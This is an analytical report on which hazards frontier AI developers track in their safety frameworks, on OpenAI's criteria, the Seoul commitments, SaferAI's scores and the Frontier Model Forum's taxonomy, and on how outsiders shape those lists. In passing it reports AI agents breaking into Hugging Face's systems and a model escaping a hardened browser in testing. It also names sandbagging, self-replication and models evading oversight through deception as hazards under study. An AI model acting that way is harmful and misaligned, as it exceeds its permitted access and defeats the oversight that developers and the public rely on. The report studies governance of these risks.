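# Outside input into which hazards frontier AI developers track

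## What it means for a developer to track a hazard

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of them publish a policy, called a framework, that sets out which severe hazards the company tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. The lists of hazards are short. They usually include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but leave out most of the harms that people associate with AI, such as fraud and lost jobs. Each company decides its own list, but weapons scientists, independent testers, governments and campaign groups try to influence the choice. To judge how far they succeed, readers need to know what a company commits to when it lists a hazard.

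A hazard is a tracked category when a developer names it in its framework and ties it to tests, thresholds or safeguards. Each category should have a threat model, an account of who or what could cause the harm, through what steps, and with what contribution from the AI. The developer can use the threat model to decide what to test for and where to set the threshold, which is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt.

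OpenAI's framework is useful to study because the company has published its reasons for including some hazards and leaving out others. The first version dates from December 2023. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI was still assessing its models against the same three categories in November 2026, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

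### From a test result to a halt

Each of OpenAI's categories has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

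Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a report for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can declare that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and costlier evidence such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the panel recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the panel, though a committee of the board may review the decision and the board may reverse it. Outside experts can give opinions but have no vote.

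The protections that a High rating requires depend on the category. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For cyberattacks, it must also guard against the model acting on its own against the company's intentions, and must do so before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the framework requires only the security controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest flagship model had reached High for self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity.

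At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. It first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and set out the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led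 assessment, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities.

The halt was real, but partial and short. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it. Even so, the category obliged the company to look for a specific capability, announce that it had found it, and delay valuable work, which an ordinary product rule would not have done.

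Developers don't track most hazards this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains results on self-harm, violence, sexual content and the protection of users under 18. For these hazards, OpenAI takes difficult conversations from real use, measures how often the model responds safely, and compares the score with the previous model's. A bad result could presumably delay a launch, but the framework sets no capability threshold for these hazards and no duty to stop training. OpenAI puts its assessment of the tracked categories in a separate chapter. A company can also deal with a hazard mainly by forbidding certain uses and investigating accounts that break the rules, as OpenAI has done with political persuasion since it took persuasion off its list in 2025.

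Naming a hazard is also not enough to count as tracking it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It lists four hazards: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions when they cannot correct or stop it) and harmful manipulation. The first three have tiers of rising capability. Harmful manipulation has none, and OpenAI says only that its approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The upper CBRN tiers describe biological and chemical weapons but leave out nuclear and radiological ones. Anyone who compared developers' lists only by their headings would miss both gaps.

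### How OpenAI admits a hazard

The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* introduced five criteria, and a hazard must meet all of them to become what OpenAI calls a Tracked Category:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
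4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI may make a capability a Research Category if it doesn't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI then works with outside experts on the threat model and on ways to measure the capability, and may start tracking it later. The 2025 list has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

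Nuclear weapons show how the criteria work. OpenAI moved them from the tracked list to the research list in 2025. It explained the move in general terms, without a verdict on each criterion, so this paragraph applies its definitions to its stated reasons. A group that wants a bomb could use a model to fill gaps in its knowledge of weapon design. The group would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which no model can supply, so this causal path is narrow, but it is probably plausible enough to pass. The harm would clearly be severe and irreversible. It is harder to say whether the danger is net new. States have built nuclear weapons without AI, so the answer depends on whether a model could enable a smaller or poorer group to build one.

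Answering that requires measurement, and nuclear weapons development fails this criterion. The knowledge needed to turn a textbook diagram into a working weapon is classified, so a company cannot easily write test questions about it, or mark the answers, without access to secrets. OpenAI itself concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Failing one criterion is enough to keep a hazard off the tracked list, even if it could kill more people than most of the hazards on it.

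The criteria therefore sort hazards partly by danger and partly by the state of the science, which affects what outsiders can achieve. People with security clearances could remove the obstacle to tracking nuclear risk by helping to design a test for it. Researchers could do something similar for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running against resistance. OpenAI left that hazard off the tracked list because its threat model was not yet mature, so a convincing one could help. A group worried about a slow erosion of trust in elections has a much harder task. If the harm is gradual and reversible, the fifth criterion excludes it by definition, and better evidence that it is large would not help. The group would have to persuade OpenAI to change the criterion, or persuade a legislature to impose a different one. California and the EU have already had some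 effect of this kind. In the document it wrote for them, OpenAI uses a much lower bar for severity, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

### Four effects of outside input

Outside input can widen a developer's list by adding a category, or narrow it by removing one. It can reshape a category by changing the threat model but keeping the name. It can also harmonise the lists of different developers by making them more alike. One recommendation can do several of these at once. For example, three developers might all accept an expert panel's advice to start tracking loss of control, to judge biological risk by how much a model helps novices rather than trained scientists, and to leave manipulation to product rules.

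| Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | biological, cyber | biological (new threat model), cyber, loss of control |
| B | biological, cyber, nuclear | biological (new threat model), cyber, nuclear, loss of control |
| C | biological, cyber, manipulation | biological (new threat model), cyber, loss of control |

The panel has widened all three lists, narrowed C's as well, and changed the biological category in each. It has also made the lists more alike: three of the four hazards that anyone tracks are now on every list, up from two of four. Counting hazards would show little change, because C's list still has three entries and the three companies together still track four different hazards. If B had also dropped nuclear weapons, the lists would have become identical but the total would have fallen to three, so agreement between developers doesn't prove that they are tracking more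 hazards.

Reshaping is the easiest of the four to overlook because the headings stay the same, but it can matter more than a new entry. A model that saves a professional virologist little time may greatly help a beginner. A developer that shifts its concern from experts to beginners may therefore find that a model it had considered safe is over the threshold.

### Evidence that outside input caused a change

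A developer that changes its list after receiving advice may have been about to change it anyway. The most direct evidence that the advice mattered is the developer's stated reason. OpenAI acknowledges in one footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and in another that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. There is little reason to doubt these specific credits, but they go to competitors. Acknowledgements of people outside the industry are mostly vaguer. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment incorporates feedback "where appropriate" from academic researchers, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers fund and that has its own test for which risks belong on such lists. OpenAI does not connect any of these advisers to a particular category. Stated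 reasons also call for some skepticism, since a company can look more responsible by crediting experts or more competent by crediting its own research.

Timing mostly helps to rule out causes, since advice that arrived after a decision cannot have caused it. It helps much less when several possible causes arrive together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons to slow down, while the company's later account links the two-week pause to the break-in. Axios reported that OpenAI insisted its new safety measures as a whole were not simply a reaction to the break-in. These explanations leave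 it unclear how much each public event mattered, and the influence of a private briefing will be even harder to establish.

Comparing developers is often the most informative check. Suppose the panel in the example above had briefed only A and B. If those two added loss of control and C did not, the briefing would be a good explanation. If C also added it in the same months, a common cause would be more likely, such as a new law or a jump in model capabilities. Even this comparison is imperfect, because C might have copied A. Developers read one another's frameworks, and OpenAI drew on Meta's. Public recommendations are harder to check this way because they reach every company at once, which leaves no group without the advice to compare against.

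All of these checks rely on documents that companies write for other purposes. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing a model, but reserves the right to redact for safety or to protect intellectual property. Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of what biologists told a company about its threat model could help someone carry out the steps, and advice on nuclear weapons may be illegal to publish. But much of the information is missing because nothing obliges the company to publish it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers expert input in a single paragraph, in which OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain" such input but gives no names, dates or account of advice it turned down. If advice persuaded a company to keep a category it had planned to drop, there would be no public record of it.

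OpenAI has promised slightly more for the future: it will publish any material change to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The precedent is not very encouraging for anyone tracing outside influence, though, because none of the twelve entries in the change log of the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* identifies an outside person or body that asked for the change.

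## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. The frameworks were due by that summit.

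OpenAI and Anthropic had little new to do, since both had published frameworks in 2023. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the pledge as a way to spread practices like her company's. The Seoul commitments came too late to influence which hazards those two early frameworks listed, but they are probably why several other signatories published a list at all.

### What the companies promised about outsiders

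The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before release, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not keep risks below the thresholds, they would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. The pledge is voluntary and has no penalties.

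Under clause II, which deals most directly with outside advice, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI would consult the US government and Zhipu the Chinese government. The commitments do not define "trusted actors". Under the same clause, companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and align the thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined.

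None of this gives outsiders a say over which hazards a company lists. The commitments refer throughout to "severe risks" but never mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or any other specific risk. Suppose a company that tracks only cyberattacks asks its government about thresholds. Officials might persuade it to worry about less skilled attackers and so set a lower threshold. They might also tell it to start tracking biological weapons, but the company could ignore that and still honour clause II as written.

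A few other passages come somewhat closer to providing for outside input on hazards. The companies said they would use internal and external testers to check their models for "severe and novel threats", which could turn up a hazard that nobody had listed. Under Clause I, they should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Clause V is the most relevant, because it says companies should take account of emerging best practice, international standards and science on identifying risks. A biologist or a campaign group could cite it when proposing a new category of hazard. But the company would still decide whether the proposal counted as best practice, and it would not have to reply.

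In Clause VIII, companies separately promise to disclose "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the models' risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. Still, this could have been the most useful clause for tracing outside influence. A framework's adequacy surely depends on which hazards it covers, so a company that added a hazard on an expert's advice ought to mention the expert. OpenAI's general remark that it takes feedback "where appropriate" from several kinds of adviser barely fulfills this promise.

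### The ministers' search for shared thresholds

Governments tried to go further the next day. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would work with companies, civil society and academics, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

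Unlike the companies, the ministers named hazards, giving two examples of models that "could" pose severe risks. One is a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying itself and adapting without permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and they include manipulation only as a way for a model to evade oversight, not as a harm to voters or consumers. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

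The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, did most of the follow-up work. It ran an expert survey and a public consultation in the second half of 2024. In the consultation notice, *Seeking your views*, the OECD asked whether computing power was a suitable basis for thresholds, what other kinds of threshold would be valuable, how governments or companies could set them, and what requirements should apply above them. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute also brought experts together to discuss thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

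That was some way short of proposals agreed by governments, and the summit had changed direction. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and put investment first. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk rather than just deprioritising it. Companies had been due to bring their frameworks to this summit. By his account, the presentations about them took place offsite, in hotels that participating organisations had booked in a hurry. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an advocate of the original safety agenda and was plainly disappointed, but later evidence supports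 him on thresholds. It was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how anyone should set them when the results of the expert survey, which had 166 participants, came out in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not revive the plan. The companies' frameworks, despite their faults, are the part of the Seoul agreements that has lasted. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, this time including both the United States and China, had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi without concrete commitments. The summit also produced a new voluntary pledge for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called one of the meeting's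 tangible results. Time noted that it made no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts at coordination, and quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The next meeting is due in Geneva in 2027.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Twelve of the signatories had published a framework when SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It does not place IBM or Samsung in either group.

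The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A company scores 0% if it does not mention a practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it addresses it moderately well, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings and another for the fourth, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

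The median score was 18% overall, 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysis, 21% for treatment and 20% for governance. These scores are very low, but the researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It may be fairer to compare the companies with a hypothetical one that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. That company would score 54% overall and 47% for identifying risks, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

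The table gives each company's overall score, its score for identifying risks, and the criteria most relevant to which hazards companies list and whom they consult.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Covers known hazards | Justifies exclusions | Looks for unknown hazards | Outside review of threat models | Consults public or regulators on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
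| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% | 25% | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
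| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 25% | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies each cover two to four of the same four hazards: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. Most give no reason for leaving a hazard out, but Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This reason resembles OpenAI's requirement that a hazard be measurable.

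OpenAI's score of 75% for covering known hazards is probably too high, because Stelling and colleagues credit the company with tracking four autonomy-related hazards that its framework lists only as Research Categories.

The scores for finding new kinds of hazard are the worst in this group apart from those for consultation. To do well, a company would have to commit to an open-ended search before release, by its own staff or by outsiders, for dangers not yet on its list. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI's framework once included a workstream for adding new categories, and that first version acknowledged that the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta does better on a separate criterion about new hazards that emerge after release. It scores 50% for the search and 75% for acting on what it finds, because it describes periodic workshops with experts and allows for "entirely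 new risk domains". It also mentions working with external experts "where relevant". Together, these provisions are the clearest route in any of the twelve frameworks by which an outsider might add a hazard, although Meta does not say how often the workshops happen.

The last column is the closest thing to a test of clause II. To score high, a company would need a structured process for hearing the public's views on how much risk is acceptable, and would have to specify when regulators must have input. Eleven companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and on information from industry forums when it sets thresholds, which is not really consultation with the public or regulators.

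A score of zero means that the framework describes no such process, though the company may still talk to officials. OpenAI scored zero even though it mentions feedback from the US government in its risk assessments. Clause II is also looser than the criterion, since a "trusted actor" could be a private consultant. But the companies had promised to publish an explanation of how they chose their thresholds, and the framework would have been the natural place to mention any government help. Some companies are much more forthcoming about the information they share with governments and other companies, and Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% on this. Anthropic, for example, promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its baseline standard.

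The scores for outside review of threat models are higher, but Anthropic's 50% is based on a remark that the company expects audits of its security to include independent validation of the threat modelling. That threat modelling concerns the theft of models, so such audits would not let a virologist challenge the company's account of how someone might build a biological weapon.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having external teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function" and made several thresholds vaguer. For AI research, it had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but it removed that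 figure. Both companies had promised at Seoul to publicly explain any changes to their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact scores. The researchers scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with careful private practices but a short framework does badly, while one that makes promises and breaks them does well. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. They also scored whether a company describes a process, regardless of the process's quality. Other raters have reached quite different results. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them almost the same score.

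SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and the general pattern holds regardless, but G42's rank deserves some suspicion. The scores are also old now, and Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy. A new version in February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation, and OpenAI has since published its second framework for regulators. The scores are best read as a record of what companies were willing to put in writing in the first year or so after the Seoul deadline.

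### Broad wording and different home governments

The pledge's vagueness may have contributed to the weak results, but a stricter text might have had fewer signatures. The signatories answered to governments in Washington, Beijing, Abu Dhabi, Paris, Ottawa and Seoul, which had no common view of AI risk. China did not sign even the ministers' short list of examples, though a Chinese company signed the commitments. The companies also disagreed with one another. In his statement for the announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. Most other signatories would not have put these on a list of catastrophic risks. The phrase "home governments as appropriate" let each company take advice from its own state without accepting anyone else's list.

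There is also a scientific argument for loose wording. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". A list fixed in May 2024 might have locked in that year's guesses about what mattered. Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They think vague and changeable frameworks may suit companies that are still learning to manage these risks, but that regulators and the public can't use such frameworks to hold anyone to account.

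The diplomatic argument has held up less well than the scientific one. By the study's count, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute. Nine of the twelve published frameworks came from American companies. Broad wording got companies from many countries to sign but did much less to make them follow through. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who supported the pledge, asked at the time for thresholds that were "interoperable" across companies and countries. Separate consultations with different governments were never likely to produce such thresholds.

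Companies also made little use of their freedom to choose different hazards. The commitments did not require them to track CBRN or cyberattacks, but most did, and few tracked much else. Some of that similarity probably comes from later companies copying the 2023 frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, which has published its own account of the hazards its members agree on, may also have contributed.

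## The Frontier Model Forum and the boundary of frontier risk

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six of the largest American developers compare their approaches to severe risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the day before the Seoul pledge. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and its members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* put its revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

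Only members have seats on the board, one each. Most board members work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute. A university or a campaign group could therefore advise the Forum but not become a member. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Forum's executive director said he would not advocate specific policies.

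The Forum is outside any one company but still part of the industry. Its advice to Meta may well come from people at Google or Anthropic, and biologists or officials influence it only when it invites them.

The Frontier Model Forum focuses "primarily" on significant risks to public safety and security, and names CBRN and advanced cyber threats as examples. In 2025 it had four workstreams: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks themselves. By 2026 it had added a fifth, on nuclear risks. It has no workstream on loss of control. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 23 issue briefs and technical reports, five of them specifically about biology. None has autonomy or loss of control in its title. The closest are probably a brief on monitoring models' written reasoning and another on securing AI agents.

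### Four features and three domains

The Forum explained why frameworks cover so few hazards in a technical report of June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It surveyed its members' practices and concluded that frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

1. Heightened marginal risk: the model adds to the danger and is not just an equally good substitute for existing tools such as search engines. It might, for instance, let unskilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.
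2. Severity and scale: the effects on public safety and security could be severe, with serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
3. Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
4. Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous, or irreversible once something has triggered it.

These are close to the five criteria that OpenAI had published in April 2025. Since OpenAI's came first, the Forum's report cannot have caused them, although private discussions at the Forum might have influenced both. However, the Forum sets a lower threshold for economic damage, so a cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be severe enough for the Forum but not for OpenAI, which requires hundreds of billions. The Forum also doesn't require a hazard to be measurable, so nuclear weapons, which fail OpenAI's measurability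 criterion, could stay on a list based on the Forum's criteria.

The first feature depends heavily on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose that 1% of novices could complete a dangerous project with the tools of 2023, and that five new models each raise that rate by one percentage point. A developer that compares each model with the one before, and treats an increase of three points as significant, would never find a significant increase, even though the rate would rise from 1% to 6%. If it compared each model with the 2023 tools instead, it would find a significant increase at the third model. The Forum calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. The report leaves the choice of baseline open, and the Forum's members have made different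 choices.

Developers use threat modelling to find out whether a credible path exists. In the Forum's description, analysts first consult experts and pick a severe risk that deserves closer study. They can work backwards from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where an attacker would need help from AI. They can also work forwards from something a model does well, such as finding software flaws, and ask how it might lead to harm. The Forum recommends combining the two. Analysts then use forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and studies of comparable technologies. The result should be a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities that would help, and the other tools the attacker would need. Developers can then design tests and safeguards around it.

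The Forum says consensus is emerging in this way on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and "advanced autonomous behavior". The third covers both AI systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. It overlaps with loss of control and with the self-improvement category that OpenAI tracks. "Consensus" slightly overstates the agreement, because the evidence is that every member's framework includes risks in at least two of the three domains, which means a member could leave one out.

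The Forum expects the list to change, since more domains may reach consensus as evidence develops. It considers the four features a useful way to decide whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework. Some developers look for such risks by studying how people use their models or consulting experts from other fields. But SaferAI's scores showed that hardly any developers had committed in writing to an open-ended search before release.

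### What the features do to slower harms

The features can be applied to a harm that no member tracks. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to screen job applications, and it unfairly marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Human recruiters discriminate too, but a popular model could repeat one error across a whole economy, so the marginal risk might be high enough. The path to harm is plausible, probably more so than the path to an AI-assisted pandemic. If five million people each lost $4,000 a year in pay, the annual cost would be $20 billion, which is on the Forum's scale for economic damage. The Forum counts large economic losses as catastrophic, though a strict reader might object that lost pay isn't a matter of public safety and security.

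The fourth feature, velocity and irreversibility, is the one that excludes discrimination. The harm builds up one rejected application at a time. Auditors can detect it in hiring records, the developer can correct the model, and employers can stop using it. Some victims will never recover the lost years of their careers, but society has time to notice the problem and limit it.

Labour displacement fails for the same reason, though less clearly. A million workers who each lost $40,000 in annual income would together lose $40 billion a year, and general-purpose AI could plausibly cause this where older tools could not. If the losses were spread over several years, governments would see them in employment statistics and could respond. But the fourth feature, taken literally, requires only that harm be instantaneous *or* potentially irreversible, and a 58-year-old whose occupation disappears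 may never find comparable work. The Forum mostly excludes such cases by adding that frontier risks typically lack adequate warning signs. Layoffs across many industries within a few months would be much harder to classify, and the report gives no time threshold for deciding.

There is a decent argument for the fourth feature, because a framework's special power is to delay or stop a model before anyone is hurt, and this matters most when nobody can repair the damage later. The Forum also points out that many developers manage a wider range of risks through other policies. But harms that could be corrected won't necessarily be. OpenAI's tests for self-harm and violence, for example, do not oblige the company to halt.

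The Forum also argues, less convincingly, that the risks in frameworks are generally acknowledged across jurisdictions and sometimes covered by international law, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That is a fair description of biological weapons. But nearly every country has ratified the United Nations convention against racial discrimination, and no comparable treaty covers AI systems that improve themselves. If international agreement were the test, discrimination would have a better claim to inclusion than self-improving AI, which is one of the three consensus domains.

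Threat modelling also directs attention to some harms more than others. The Forum defines it mainly as a way to anticipate how "threat actors" might use AI, and acknowledges that frameworks focus more on misuse than risk management does in most industries. An employer who buys a biased screening tool is not an attacker, but analysts could still find the problem by working forwards from a model's capabilities, since the Forum's method allows for unintended harm. However, the Forum's example scenarios all involve adversaries.

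### Shared work on biology

The Forum has given outsiders the most regular access in biology. It hosts bimonthly meetings at which biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies discuss threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The meetings helped inform three Forum briefs. The most important for developers' lists of tracked hazards is *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025).

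The brief sets out the Forum's "non-expert uplift" threshold, which a model crosses when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, not as proof that an attack is feasible.

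All six members already had some version of this threshold in their frameworks. The table shows how the versions differed in May 2025. It draws on the brief and on the June report, which covers the baselines in more detail.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a person who is not a subject expert | publicly available research and existing tools |
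| Anthropic | people with a basic background in science or engineering | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | an actor with few resources | none in the threshold itself |
| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skills | existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | a medium-skilled actor (High) or a low-skilled one (Critical) | current tools, including models that anyone can download |
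| OpenAI | a "novice" with basic technical training | tools of 2021 |

The companies share a label but have some real disagreements about it. OpenAI counts a person with a basic technical education as a novice, while Microsoft would probably count the same person as medium-skilled. Four of the companies use baselines that a new model must beat by "significant", "meaningful" or "material" amounts, but there is no agreed definition of these words. The Forum acknowledges that developers still have to use their own judgement, that the right baseline remains an open question, and that full consensus exists only on measuring help to low-skilled actors. Several members also had thresholds for helping experts to create new and more dangerous weapons.

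It is hard to tell how much the expert meetings contributed to the agreement that existed. The Forum bases its claim of consensus on frameworks its members had already published, which makes the brief look like a description of what the companies had decided separately. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs for the Paris summit in February 2025, after the Forum had begun its work on biology, and may have picked up the idea from that work. The brief says only that people from academia, industry and government took part in the discussions. It doesn't name them or identify any threshold that a company changed because of the discussions.

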